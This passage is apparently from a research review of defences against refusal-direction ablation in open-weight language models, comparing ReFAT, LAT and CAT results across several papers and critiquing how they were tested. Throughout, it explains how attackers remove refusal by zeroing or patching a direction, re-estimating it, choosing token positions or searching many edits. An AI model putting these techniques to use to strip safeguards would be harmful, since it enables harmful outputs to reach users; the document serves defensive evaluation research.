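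Random vectors are a very weak test in a space this large. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$ with any fixed direction, and the best of 99 usually stays below 0.05. For a small perturbation, the damage is roughly proportional to its cosine similarity with the most damaging direction. A vector with a similarity of 0.2 would therefore do only a fifth of the worst possible damage, but would almost certainly do more than any of the 99 random ones. A gradient search with the same norm limit would have been a much better test. Attackers can also do better than removing the single refusal direction. On Llama-3-8B, *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) reports an attack success rate of 88.05% after removing several directions found by search, compared with 15.09% for the single direction.

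The printed formulas also give a ratio that rises as refusal becomes less likely, because log-probabilities are negative. If the refusal has probability 0.1 and the compliant answer 0.6, the score is 2.30/0.51, or about 4.5. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.05, the model is much safer, but the score falls to about 0.07. The paper calls the score a log-likelihood ratio, which would normally be the difference $\log P(y_r) - \log P(y_c)$. In the same example, that difference rises from −1.8 to 2.8, as a safety score should.

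The ranking formula also adds the refusal direction to the activations instead of removing it. Adding it should make refusal more likely, which lowers the printed score and produces a high rank. If the formula is correct as printed, the experiment shows that adding the direction promotes refusal more than random noise does, as expected from the results of Arditi and colleagues. If both the score and the sign are misprints, the experiment tests removal as intended and would also produce a high rank, so the published ranks are compatible with either experiment.

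These problems don't affect the training, because ReFAT's loss does not use the score, but they weaken the argument that training against this one edit protects a model from other perturbations. Even on the intended reading, the evidence covers only directions from the last few layers, while ReFAT removes directions from three-quarters of the model's layers.

### The loss and the training loop

ReFAT needs a set $D_r$ of harmful requests paired with refusals and a set $D_u$ of harmless requests paired with helpful answers. Unlike targeted LAT and continuous adversarial training (CAT), it needs no harmful answers, because it has no adversary aiming for them and no "away" term in its loss. Written out with $p$ as the probability of removing the direction, the loss is

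$$\begin{aligned} L(\theta) = &-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}\big[p\,\log P_\theta^{\text{removed}}(y\mid x) + (1-p)\,\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\big] \\ &-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_u}\big[\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\big] \end{aligned}$$

where $P_\theta^{\text{removed}}$ is the probability the model assigns while the direction is missing. Suppose the loss on a refusal is 0.2 in normal conditions and 2.0 with the direction removed. With $p = 0.5$, the expected loss is 1.1, of which 1.0 comes from the disturbed case. The easiest way to lower it is to learn to refuse without the direction.

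Yu and colleagues train as follows:

1. Every four updates, sample 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests from the training data, run the current model on them, and compute a new refusal direction for each layer.
2. Draw a batch of harmful requests with their refusals and harmless requests with their answers.
3. With probability 0.5, remove the direction from the activations of all the harmful requests in the batch. Never perturb the harmless ones.
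4. Compute the loss and update the weights.

The removal costs no extra backward passes, which makes ReFAT cheaper than a gradient search. The finished model runs without any removal.

The directions need recomputing because training changes the activations. If the model moved its refusal signal to another direction, removing the original one would no longer affect that signal, and the model would learn little from the training. But the benefit of recomputing is disputed. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes DeepRefusal, a related defence that also removes the direction at random during training. In its tests on Llama-3-8B, a single static direction, combined with training on replies that open harmfully, worked better than separate directions for each layer or directions recomputed during training.

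ReFAT is ordinary refusal training when the removal probability is 0, and at 1 it never trains the model to refuse harmful requests in its normal state. Yu and colleagues tried 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and found that 0.5 best balanced safety on plain and adversarial requests. *Beyond Surface Alignment* likewise reports that small values train the model too little against attacks, while large ones cause over-refusal.

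Yu and colleagues also varied which layers to perturb. Training was often most stable when they removed the direction from the last 75% or the last 50% of layers. They chose 75%, which is layers 8 to 32 in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and layers 7 to 28 in Gemma-7B. They compared settings on only 40 AdvBench requests because attacks such as GCG take a lot of compute. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), which proposes another defence against abliteration, keeps the settings of 32 samples, 75% of layers and a refresh every four steps in its reproduction of ReFAT.

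The updates go into low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze the original weight matrices and learn a correction to each one as a product of two much smaller matrices. The rank, the inner dimension of that product, limits how complicated the correction can be. Yu and colleagues give the rank as 64 in their main text, but their table of settings lists 128 for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and 64 for Gemma-7B. The learning rate is 0.00002 for all three models.

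Training makes one pass through 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones and 150 XSTest examples. The harmless requests come from UltraChat, and Llama-3-8B generated the answers for XSTest. With a batch size of 32, one pass takes no more than about 320 updates. Further passes made the models overfit and raised the average attack success rate.

Anyone reimplementing ReFAT would have to resolve two inconsistencies in the paper. The text says to measure the direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, but the pseudocode uses the current batch, and the batch size for Gemma-7B is only 8. The notation for the perturbed activations covers only the last token of the request, while the text refers to the representations of the whole instruction. An attacker who ablates a model normally edits the activations at every token, so perturbing only the last one would prepare the model less well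 for the attack.

### Subtraction, projection and patching

The biggest ambiguity is what "removing" the direction means. The loss and the pseudocode subtract the full difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The text describes removing the direction, which suggests a projection that sets the component along it to zero. The ablation attack that Yu and colleagues use for testing sets that component to its average on harmless prompts.

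In this example, an activation has a component of 5 along the refusal direction. The average component is 4.8 for harmful prompts and 0.8 for harmless ones, so the mean difference has length 4. The last column shows what happens to a harmful prompt whose component starts at 3.

| Edit | New component | Starting from 5 | Starting from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean difference | old value − 4 | 1 | −1 |
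| Project the direction out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Project it out and patch in the harmless average | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Marshall and colleagues derive all three edits from a single decomposition of the activation. Subtraction shifts every prompt by the same amount, so the differences between prompts remain. Projection sets every prompt's component to zero, a value the model may not normally produce. Patching sets it to a value typical of harmless prompts. They found that Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent language model, produced gibberish after projection to zero but coherent text after patching.

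Yu and colleagues found that the components of harmless prompts are not centred near zero in Llama-3-8B, so setting the component to zero may not stop that model from refusing and could push its activations outside their usual range. The harmless components lie closer to zero in Gemma-2B, one of the models Arditi and colleagues studied. Yu and colleagues suggest this may explain why Arditi and colleagues reported no damage from zeroing.

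Following the printed loss literally could also make the subtractions accumulate, because the residual stream carries each one into the next layer. If the direction and the mean difference stayed the same across layers, and the layers added nothing along that direction, subtracting 4 at each layer would take a component of 5 to 1, then −3, then −7. Projection avoids this because removing a component that is already zero changes nothing.

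Yu and colleagues say they left the harmless average out of training because computing it slowed training and brought little improvement. This suggests that their code projects the direction out, which could let the model learn a shortcut. Disturbed harmful requests would have a component of exactly 0 along that direction, while undisturbed harmless ones would average 0.8, so the model could treat a zero as a sign of harm. An attacker could defeat that rule by patching in 0.8. The ablation test patches in the harmless average, and the ReFAT-trained Llama-3-8B still gave harmful answers to only 10.4% of requests, so the model must have learned more than the shortcut.

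Projecting the direction out of both groups of prompts makes their averages identical, since the direction is the difference between those averages:

$$\mathbf{r} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{0}$$

Marshall and colleagues note that projection removes all linearly accessible information about a concept from the activation. A model that still refuses has to rely on something else. Harmful and harmless prompts can have the same average activation and still differ in more complicated patterns, which the feed-forward networks can detect. Attention can also bring in information from tokens where the measured direction misses part of the difference. ReFAT trains the model to use whatever such evidence remains.

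### Results on jailbreak prompts

Yu and colleagues tested the trained models on 400 requests, half from HarmBench and half from AdvBench. The table gives attack success rates. Refusal training uses the same data as ReFAT but never removes the refusal direction.

| Model and training | No attack | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | HumanJailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, undefended | 10.4% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 2.1% | 7.1% |
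| Refusal training | 4.9% | 28.3% | 29.1% | 1.5% | 7.2% |
| CAT | 7.4% | 11.8% | 16.1% | 0.8% | 8.0% |
| ReFAT | 7.6% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |
| Mistral-7B, undefended | 41.1% | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 72.9% |
| Refusal training | 13.5% | 57.5% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 15.3% |
| CAT | 9.7% | 19.9% | 45.7% | 32.4% | 10.1% |
| ReFAT | 5.8% | 16.6% | 21.8% | 28.5% | 6.5% |
| Gemma-7B, undefended | 28.7% | 61.4% | 38.4% | 13.0% | 26.2% |
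| Refusal training | 5.1% | 54.7% | 29.5% | 11.8% | 9.9% |
| CAT | 4.4% | 14.9% | 14.8% | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| ReFAT | 5.2% | 11.6% | 8.8% | 6.5% | 9.9% |

Comparing ReFAT with refusal training alone isolates the effect of removing the direction, which is large where undefended models are weakest. On Gemma-7B, refusal training lowers GCG's success rate by less than 7 points, while ReFAT lowers it by almost 50. On HumanJailbreaks, however, refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement on Mistral-7B and all of it on Gemma-7B. Undefended Llama-3-8B already resists AutoDAN and HumanJailbreaks, so its results on those attacks are weak evidence about any defence.

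ReFAT's advantage over CAT is clearest against PAIR, which succeeds 21.8% of the time on the ReFAT version of Mistral-7B and 45.7% on the CAT version. Against GCG on Llama-3-8B, CAT is ahead by 1.5 points, about six requests out of 400, which is too few to rank the two methods. The LAT model released by Sheshadri and colleagues does better than either against GCG but worse against PAIR.

The comparison somewhat favours ReFAT. Yu and colleagues tuned ReFAT's removal probability and layers on requests from AdvBench, the dataset that also supplies half of the test requests. They ran CAT with its published settings, after finding that small changes often did serious damage. They don't report how much results vary between training runs, so the smaller differences could be partly luck.

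### Failures in other languages and registers

With the refusal direction removed, the ReFAT-trained Llama-3-8B often starts in the cheerful tone of a model about to comply, then declines or explains why the request is harmful. In these examples, an agreeable opening no longer leads to a harmful answer. Some GCG prompts still succeed, and Yu and colleagues show two. One drew a reply in Italian that apologised and then supplied the requested code, and the other drew harmful instructions in slangy English.

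Their explanation is that these prompts lead the model into language very unlike the harmless Alpaca instructions used to measure the refusal direction, and they recommend using more varied text. This seems plausible, but they also say that the directions removed during training come from the training data, whose harmless conversations are from UltraChat. Two examples are also too few to show how often changing the language or register works. A direct test would be to translate the same requests into several languages and compare the success rates before and after ReFAT.

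The attacks that still succeed also count against the idea that jailbreaks work only by suppressing this one direction. On the ReFAT version of Mistral-7B, AutoDAN succeeds 28.5% of the time, while removing the direction succeeds 21.1% of the time, so at least some AutoDAN prompts must do something that removal does not. Brugere and colleagues argue that the robustness of ReFAT and similar defences depends on the particular estimate of the direction used in training, and that an attacker can measure a new one on the finished model using different prompts, a different layer or a different token position.

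## Testing with a single ablation, and why published results disagree

The simplest test of a defence gives the attacker one attempt at ablation. The tester runs the defended model on harmful and harmless prompts, measures its refusal direction once, removes that direction, and gives the edited model new harmful requests. A judge then scores the replies. The tester repeats this on the undefended model, because a defended model's attack success rate (ASR) means little by itself. If the defended model's ASR is 45%, the defence has done little if the undefended model's ASR is 53%, but has nearly halved the ASR if the undefended figure is 85%.

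Published figures for undefended Llama-3-8B do differ that much. Yu and colleagues report 53.3%, *Decoy Direction Optimization* reports 85.1%, and *SOM Directions are Better than One* reports 15.09% for removing a single direction. Results for defended models conflict even more.

### The conflicting results

On Llama-3-8B, Yu and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 45.0% for latent adversarial training (LAT), 36.5% for continuous adversarial training (CAT) and 10.4% for ReFAT. With LAT, the attack succeeded on about 33 fewer requests out of 400 than it did on the undefended model. On Mistral-7B, CAT lowered the rate from 85.6% to 67.2%, and ReFAT lowered it to 21.1%. On Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 92.8% to 64.4% with CAT and to 18.8% with ReFAT. Ordinary refusal training, which uses no adversary, did better than CAT on Gemma-7B, with a rate of 44.2%. Yu and colleagues conclude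 that ReFAT is the only one of these defences that works against ablation.

*Decoy Direction Optimization* reports a very different result for LAT, and its results for ReFAT depend heavily on the model. The table gives the paper's attack success rates. The paper did not test CAT.

| Model | Undefended, no attack | ReFAT, no attack | Undefended, ablated | LAT, ablated | ReFAT, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
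| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 0.0% | 85.1% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 27.0% | 0.3% | 84.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5% | 8.5% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.3% | 0.0% | 66.5% | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.6% | 41.5% | 86.3% | 4.2% | 57.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 26.1% | 18.2% | 87.0% | 59.2% | 52.9% |

Two of LAT's three zeros are not evidence that the defence works. The LAT versions of Yi-1.5-9B and Qwen3-8B scored 1.00 and 2.35 out of 10 on MT-Bench before any attack, so they could hardly answer anything, harmful or not. The LAT version of Gemma-2-9B kept its MT-Bench score, but it refused many harmless requests that looked risky.

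Brugere and colleagues found little benefit from either LAT or ReFAT. On Qwen2.5-7B, plain ablation produced a mean harm score of 0.801 on the undefended model, 0.608 with LAT and 0.734 with ReFAT. They trained each defence three times and attacked each trained model three times, so each defence's score is an average of nine runs.

They also rank the defences across eight models, from 1 to 14 billion parameters, by a composite score. The score is the product of average safety across five attacks, reply quality, and the share of MMLU accuracy that the model keeps, so higher is better. LAT averages 0.517, the undefended models 0.469 and ReFAT 0.391. ReFAT scores below the undefended model on five of the eight. Plain ablation is only one of the five attacks, so a low composite score doesn't necessarily mean that a defence fails this test.

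### How the attacks differ

All three papers remove a difference in means measured at the last token of the prompt, but they differ in almost everything else.

| | Yu and colleagues | *Decoy Direction Optimization* | Brugere and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts for measuring the direction | 500 harmful, 500 harmless | 128 harmful, 128 harmless | 300 harmful, 300 harmless |
| Directions removed | One for each layer | One for each layer | One, from a chosen layer, removed throughout the model |
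| New value along the direction | Average on harmless prompts | Zero | Zero |
| Test requests | HarmBench and AdvBench | HarmBench and JailbreakBench | CatQA |
| Score | ASR, average of three judges | ASR, average of three judges | Harm score from one classifier |
| Defended models | LAT downloaded, CAT and ReFAT trained for the paper | Downloaded for Llama-3-8B, trained for the paper otherwise | All trained for the paper |

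Differences in judging are unlikely to explain the gap between 53.3% and 85.1% on undefended Llama-3-8B, because both papers average verdicts from the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 2 and a version of StrongREJECT. More lenient judging in the later paper, *Decoy Direction Optimization*, should also have raised its rate without an attack, but that rate is 3.8%, compared with 10.4% in Yu and colleagues.

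Judges still matter. *Decoy Direction Optimization* also repeats its ablation several times on the same model, using only Llama Guard 2 as the judge. The first round, an ordinary single ablation, has an ASR of 73% on the undefended model, while the three judges together give 86.0% for the same kind of ablation on JailbreakBench.

Differences in the test requests can't explain much of the gap either. Half of the requests used by Yu and colleagues came from HarmBench, where *Decoy Direction Optimization* measured an attack success rate of at least 83.2%. If Yu and colleagues' attack had succeeded on 83.2% of that half, its overall average of 53.3% would mean it succeeded on only 23.4% of the other half, which came from AdvBench. Nothing suggests that the attack would succeed so much less often on AdvBench's blunt commands.

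*Decoy Direction Optimization* also compared two versions of the ablation, one that removes the direction only from the input to each layer and one that also removes it from the outputs of the attention and feed-forward modules. On undefended Llama-3-8B, their ASRs differed by at most four points. Measuring the direction from a different sample of prompts changed the ASR by about one point. The attack therefore seems stable within one laboratory, and the large differences appear between laboratories.

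That leaves the choice of edit, zeroing the component or replacing it with its average on harmless prompts, as a likely cause. Which edit is stronger depends on that average. Suppose the component averages 4 on harmful prompts. If it averages 1 on harmless prompts, zeroing is stronger because it moves a harmful request past the typical harmless value. If it averages −2, replacement is stronger because zeroing stops short of that value.

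Zeroing does not always do the damage that led Yu and colleagues to avoid it. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, undefended Llama-3-8B's MT-Bench score fell slightly, from 7.89 before the attack to 7.47 after one round of zeroing. Neither paper compares the two edits on the same model with everything else fixed, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

Brugere and colleagues come closest to such a comparison. Besides plain ablation, they ran affine concept editing, the method of Marshall and colleagues, which removes the direction and then adds an offset. Both attacks used the same measurement prompts. These are the mean harm scores on Qwen2.5-7B:

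| Edit | Undefended | LAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ablation | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0.734 |
| Affine concept editing | 0.576 | 0.109 | 0.769 |

LAT looks excellent under one edit and mediocre under the other. ReFAT looks slightly better than no defence under plain ablation and clearly worse under the affine edit. An attacker would choose the more damaging edit for each model, which gives 0.801 for the undefended model, 0.608 for LAT and 0.769 for ReFAT. The comparison is not exact, because one attack uses activations entering a layer and the other uses activations leaving it, and the layer is chosen separately for each. Still, if a paper had tested only one edit, its conclusions about LAT would have depended heavily on which one it used.

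Attacks also differ in their choice of layer. Removing one direction per layer is not necessarily as strong as the original attack by Arditi and colleagues, which selects a single direction. The per-layer attack removes each direction only at its own layer, so a signal along the single best direction can survive at layers where the measured direction points elsewhere. *Decoy Direction Optimization* is therefore wrong to infer that the per-layer attack is at least as strong from the fact that it removes more directions.

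Brugere and colleagues select a single direction. They try candidate layers on 40 requests and keep the layer that removes the most refusals while changing the model's predictions on harmless prompts the least. This lets the attacker search over a few layers, and the 40 requests come from the set later used for scoring, which slightly favours the attack.

However, this search counts a reply as a refusal only if one of 23 stock phrases appears in its first 150 characters. An ablated ReFAT model's replies often start in a cheerful tone and decline later, so the search could count a late refusal as compliance and choose a layer that gives a weaker attack. If that happened, ReFAT's true harm score would be higher than 0.734.

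Yu and colleagues do not specify whether they measured the refusal direction again on each trained model or reused the original model's direction. Reusing it would weaken the attack, particularly against a model whose refusal direction had changed during training.

Their test requests also weren't fully held out. They measured the direction on 500 of AdvBench's roughly 520 requests, so they must also have used nearly all of their 200 AdvBench test requests to measure it. This overlap probably had a small effect, because an average over 500 prompts depends very little on any one of them.

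### Whether both studies tested the same LAT model

A stronger attack in *Decoy Direction Optimization* could explain why undefended Llama-3-8B fares worse there, but not why LAT fares so much better, with an ASR of 6.8% compared with 45.0% in the other paper. Either the two papers tested different models, or the LAT model happens to resist one form of ablation and not the other.

Yu and colleagues attacked the model that Sheshadri and colleagues released. *Decoy Direction Optimization* probably used the same model, but the paper does not confirm this. It describes its LAT model for Llama-3-8B as a public release, but cites the earlier LAT paper by Casper and colleagues for it, and that paper's text-generation experiments used Llama-2. It cites Sheshadri and colleagues separately, under "targeted LAT". Its appendix says that the researchers trained their own versions of LAT on six model families,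 including Llama-3, although it also says the main comparison uses released models.

The other measurements are a kind of fingerprint, and they point in both directions:

| LAT version of Llama-3-8B | Yu and colleagues | *Decoy Direction Optimization* |
|---|---|---|
| ASR under GCG | 9.1% (undefended 27.1%) | 8.0% (undefended 27.7%) |
| MMLU | 63.8% (undefended 65.9%) | 67.8% (undefended 68.1%) |
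| XSTest compliance | 98.0% (undefended 97.2%) | 20.8% (undefended 94.8%) |

The GCG results match closely, but the MMLU results differ. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that their full recipe lowered MMLU by 2.5 points, which is much closer to the 2.1-point loss that Yu and colleagues reported than to the 0.3-point loss in *Decoy Direction Optimization*.

The XSTest results differ enough to suggest two different models, but the papers also measured compliance differently. Yu and colleagues used the same three judges that rate harmfulness, and a judge trained to spot harmful text may not distinguish a refusal from a harmless answer. *Decoy Direction Optimization* used GPT-4o and counted partial refusals as refusals. That stricter rule can't fully explain the gap, because the undefended model still scored 94.8% under it.

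It therefore remains unknown whether the two papers attacked the same LAT model. The second paper could have settled this by giving a file name and a checksum. If the model was the same, LAT's results depend heavily on how the direction is removed. If it wasn't, the two LAT figures don't conflict, and neither is much evidence about the method in general.

### What ReFAT's low scores on Llama-3-8B mean

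Both papers found that ReFAT greatly reduces the success of ablation on Llama-3-8B, from 53.3% to 10.4% in one and from 85.1% to 4.4% in the other. This is the best-supported result for either method, especially since the papers probably tested different ReFAT models, as Yu and colleagues do not mention releasing theirs. GCG succeeded on 13.3% of requests against their model and on 30.6% against the one in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, a slightly higher rate than with no defence.

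The lower ASR, 4.4%, doesn't show that the ReFAT model in *Decoy Direction Optimization* could still recognise harmful requests without its refusal direction. After one round of ablation, its MT-Bench score fell from 7.37 to 2.46. MT-Bench uses harmless questions, so the ablation had left the model almost useless for everything. A defender might still welcome this, because an attacker gains little from a broken model.

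One possible cause is that ReFAT's training may teach the model a shortcut, treating a zeroed refusal component as a sign of harm. The model would then also refuse MT-Bench questions when the component is zeroed, and its score would collapse. Yu and colleagues instead patch in the harmless average, which would avoid this problem, and the replies they print are fluent refusals.

This explanation would fit the numbers in both papers, but nobody has tested it. One test would be to run harmless questions through a ReFAT model under both edits and count the refusals. If the explanation is right, an attacker could avoid the breakdown by using the harmless average, and 10.4% would be the more realistic figure.

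### Retrained models and unequal tuning

Mistral-7B gives the clearest example of a failed reproduction. Without a defence, its ASR under ablation is 85.6% in Yu and colleagues' paper and 86.3% in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, so the two attacks seem about equally strong on it. With ReFAT, Yu and colleagues report 21.1%, while *Decoy Direction Optimization* reports 57.6%.

The results without any attack explain much of this difference. ReFAT training by Yu and colleagues cut harmful answers to plain requests from 41.1% to 5.8%. In the later paper, the rate was 40.6% before training and 41.5% after. That training had not made the model better at refusing even plain requests, so the model's failure under ablation is weak evidence against ReFAT.

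Several differences in the training could be responsible. The reproduction on Mistral-7B used smaller batches than the original and apparently only 150 updates, so it trained on a few thousand examples at most, compared with about 10,000 in the original. It removed the refusal direction with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, so the model was rarely trained to refuse with that direction intact. The two papers also seem to have used different releases of Mistral-7B.

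*Decoy Direction Optimization* made matters worse by keeping, for each defence and model, the configuration with the lowest ASR under ablation. This rule ignores how a model handles plain requests and how useful it is, so a LAT model with the lowest possible MT-Bench score ended up in the comparison. The ReFAT version of GLM-4-9B had an MT-Bench score of 2.84 before any attack, so its 52.9% also reflects a failed training run.

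All the models in that comparison have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so size can't explain why ReFAT's rates range from 0.0% to 57.6%. Differences between model families may contribute, but the failed training runs obscure their effect.

Brugere and colleagues avoided picking configurations in this way by training every defence at its published defaults. ReFAT's defaults come from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, but most of the eight models in the benchmark belong to other families. LAT is sensitive to its settings, so defaults may do badly on a new model for reasons that tuning could fix.

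Their own search shows how much tuning can matter. They trained 100 versions of each of five defences, and most of the defences improved their composite scores, by as much as 0.32. Representation Rerouting, which trains a model to divert its activations on harmful requests, had scored 0.459 on Qwen2.5-7B before the search, slightly below the undefended model. Its best version from the search scored 0.763. The search included ReFAT but left out LAT because of training problems.

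All three papers propose a defence, the later two as rivals to ReFAT, and each reports that its own does best or close to best. Their measurements may still be right, but researchers know their own method best and spend more effort on it. *Decoy Direction Optimization* tried 30 configurations of its own defence on each model and three to five of each competitor. No group without a defence of its own has yet settled the disagreement.

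The papers support only fairly narrow conclusions. ReFAT can make Llama-3-8B much harder to ablate with one measured direction, but only Yu and colleagues have reported this result on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. ReFAT often fails when retrained elsewhere with default or lightly tuned settings. LAT's results range from almost no protection to almost complete protection, and we can't tell from the published details how much of that range comes from the models and how much from the attacks. CAT has only the one set of measurements, in which it helps moderately at best.

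### What a single-ablation result should report

Most of this confusion comes from missing details that would take a page to write down. A result that others can rely on should include:

- The scores of the defended and undefended models, each with and without the attack. The failed Mistral-7B run is obvious only because *Decoy Direction Optimization* published the rate without an attack.
- The exact model tested. For a downloaded model, this means the repository and a checksum. For a retrained one, it means the data, the number of updates and the batch size, along with evidence that the training reproduces at least one figure from the original paper.
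- How the tester measured the direction, including the prompts, the token position and the layers, and a statement that the measurement used the defended model. None of the prompts used to measure the direction or choose the layer should appear among the test requests.
- Separate results for setting the component to zero and for setting it to the harmless average, with the more damaging one as the headline.
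- The ablated model's answers to harmless questions, scored for quality and for refusals. Without them, a low ASR could come from a broken model.
- The number of configurations tried for each defence, and the rule for choosing among them.
- The spread over several training runs. The composite score of AMRA, one of the defences that Brugere and colleagues retrained on Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 0.416 over three runs with a standard error of 0.197, so a single run could have made it look either excellent or useless.

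## Testing with an attacker who re-estimates or searches for directions

If the first ablation fails, an attacker who has downloaded the model can measure a new refusal direction on the edited model, measure it at another layer or token, or run a program that tries hundreds of edits and keeps the best. LAT and ReFAT do much worse against such an attacker. *Decoy Direction Optimization* reports that one ablation of Llama-3-8B succeeded on 6.8% of harmful requests with LAT and 4.4% with ReFAT. An automated search of an hour or less raised those rates to 82.3% and 85.3%.

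### What a single ablation leaves behind

Suppose that at one layer the average harmful and harmless activations differ by 4 on one axis and by 3 on another, and are equal on every other axis. The refusal direction there is (4, 3), or (0.8, 0.6) when scaled to length one. Removing it from the activations removes the whole difference, so the two averages become equal at that layer. An attacker who measured the difference again at the same point, with the same prompts and no changes in earlier layers, would get zero.

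If the model still refuses, it must be using information that this average did not capture. For example, half of the harmful prompts could lie at +2 along the remaining direction, (0.6, −0.8), and the other half at −2, while all harmless prompts lie at 0. Harmful and harmless prompts then both average 0, but a feed-forward network that responds to the size of the component can distinguish them. Evidence can also remain at other token positions, or in later layers that draw on them.

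The token position where the attacker measures the refusal direction greatly affects the attack's strength, even without a defence. Brugere and colleagues measured the direction in undefended Llama-3.2-1B at each of the last five tokens before the reply. Ablating the direction from the final token, the usual choice, gave a harm score of 0.453. Directions from the other four tokens gave scores from 0.290 to 0.763. A test that uses only the final token can therefore miss a much stronger attack. Brugere and colleagues did not run this comparison on LAT or ReFAT.

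An attacker gains much less by drawing a fresh sample of similar prompts, because the resulting direction is nearly the same. On the same undefended model, Brugere and colleagues measured directions from separate sets of 300 prompts and found an average cosine similarity of 0.99 between the directions.

A tester has to remove each candidate direction and see what the model does, because the direction that best separates harmful from harmless prompts may not give the strongest attack. A direction can distinguish prompts by their content without controlling refusal. Brugere and colleagues also computed a direction that accounts for how much activations vary within each group of prompts. It separated the two groups perfectly, but removing it produced a harm score of 0.395, compared with 0.540 for the ordinary difference in means.

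### What LAT does to the refusal direction

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that latent adversarial training comes closer to concentrating refusal in a few directions than to spreading it over many. Spreading it would make refusal harder to remove.

They compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one trained against perturbations of the input embeddings, and one trained with LAT. They trained both with the code of Casper and colleagues, so the LAT version used the untargeted form, with perturbations at layer 4 only. They paired each of 100 harmful requests from AdvBench with a harmless Alpaca instruction and subtracted the harmless activation from the harmful one at the last token in layer 14.

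Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions that account for most of the variation in such a set of differences. In the original model, the first component accounted for 49.4% and the second for 4.8%. The embedding-trained model had similar figures, 43.8% and 4.8%. In the LAT model they were about 54% and 20%, so the first two components together covered roughly 74% of the variation, compared with 54% in the original.

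With LAT, the first component's share of the variation grew by only about 5 percentage points, while the second's grew fourfold. Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT makes refusal easier to capture with a single vector, but these results fit a two-dimensional representation at least as well. Removing both components might work better than removing one, but their attack removed only the difference in means. The decomposition also includes every difference between AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, such as topic and style, so a component can explain much of the variation without accounting for much of refusal.

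Abbas and colleagues measured a refusal direction on each model, zeroed it at every layer and token, and tested the model on 520 harmful requests. They also attacked models with directions taken from other models. The table gives the share of requests the model still refused, so higher numbers are safer.

| Model attacked | Its own direction | Direction from the original | Direction from the LAT model |
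|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding-trained | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

The direction from the LAT model was the most effective against all three models. Removing it from the original model left about half as many refusals as removing that model's own direction. The embedding-trained model seemed the most robust of the three when its own direction was removed, refusing 38.1% of requests, but it refused only 13.7% when the LAT model's direction was removed. Most of its apparent robustness came from a poor estimate of the direction, which a better-equipped attacker could replace. Testing a defence only with the model's own direction can therefore overstate its robustness.

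The paper's title claims that LAT "improves" the representation, which could mean an improvement for the attacker or for the model. There is good evidence that LAT gives an attacker a better direction to remove, but mixed evidence that it makes the model more robust. The LAT model refuses most often of the three models, at 16.9%, when the same LAT-derived direction is removed from all of them, but least often when each model's own direction is removed.

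Abbas and colleagues describe that second result as notably worse than the original model's. But the gap of 3.5 points is too small to show that LAT made the model weaker, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (13.7% to 20.1% for the LAT model, 16.9% to 23.9% for the original). If the attacker uses whichever of the tested directions works best on each model, refusal rates are 10.8% for the original, 13.7% for the embedding-trained model and 16.9% for the LAT model. By this measure LAT helps slightly, but the LAT model still fails to refuse about five out of six harmful requests.

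The study tested one trained model per method, on an old base model. Targeted LAT, which perturbs the embeddings and four hidden layers, could change the refusal direction differently. Refusal rates also do not measure how many replies were harmful, because a broken model does not refuse either. Abbas and colleagues saw many invalid replies when they ablated the LAT model at layers 2 to 4.

### Refusal has more than one direction

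Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction is enough to switch refusal on and off in many models, but a model may have others that do the same. Brugere and colleagues summarise the later debate about this. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger and colleagues used optimisation to find several refusal directions that are representationally independent (roughly, removing one does not change how strongly the activations express another). They also found multi-dimensional cones of refusal directions, each containing every combination of a few basic directions with positive weights. They interpret these findings as evidence of distinct refusal mechanisms.

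*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* complicates this interpretation. It reports different directions for different categories of refusal, but steering along any of them produces nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Brugere and colleagues infer that the directions affect how a model refuses more than whether it refuses.

The choice of direction can still matter for ablation, because ablation tests whether the model needs a direction to refuse, while steering tests whether adding it is enough to cause refusal. If any of three directions can trigger refusal, steering along each one will have much the same effect, but removing one leaves the other two working. A model trained to refuse without one direction could learn to rely on the others, and an attacker would then have to find those as well.

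Removing more directions does not always make an attack stronger. *SOM Directions are Better than One* reported a much higher success rate on Llama-3-8B from removing several directions than from removing one. Brugere and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on eight undefended models and found it slightly weaker on average than removing one direction, with a mean harm score of 0.418 compared with 0.455. On Qwen2.5-7B it was far weaker, at 0.197 compared with 0.801. The choice of directions and layer probably matters more than the number of directions removed.

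### Re-estimating with earlier removals active

*Decoy Direction Optimization* tested defended versions of Llama-3-8B against up to eight rounds of re-estimation. In the first round, the attacker performs an ordinary ablation, removing one direction per layer. In each later round, the attacker keeps the earlier removals, reruns 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, and removes any new difference between the two sets at each layer. By the eighth round, the attacker has removed up to eight directions per layer.

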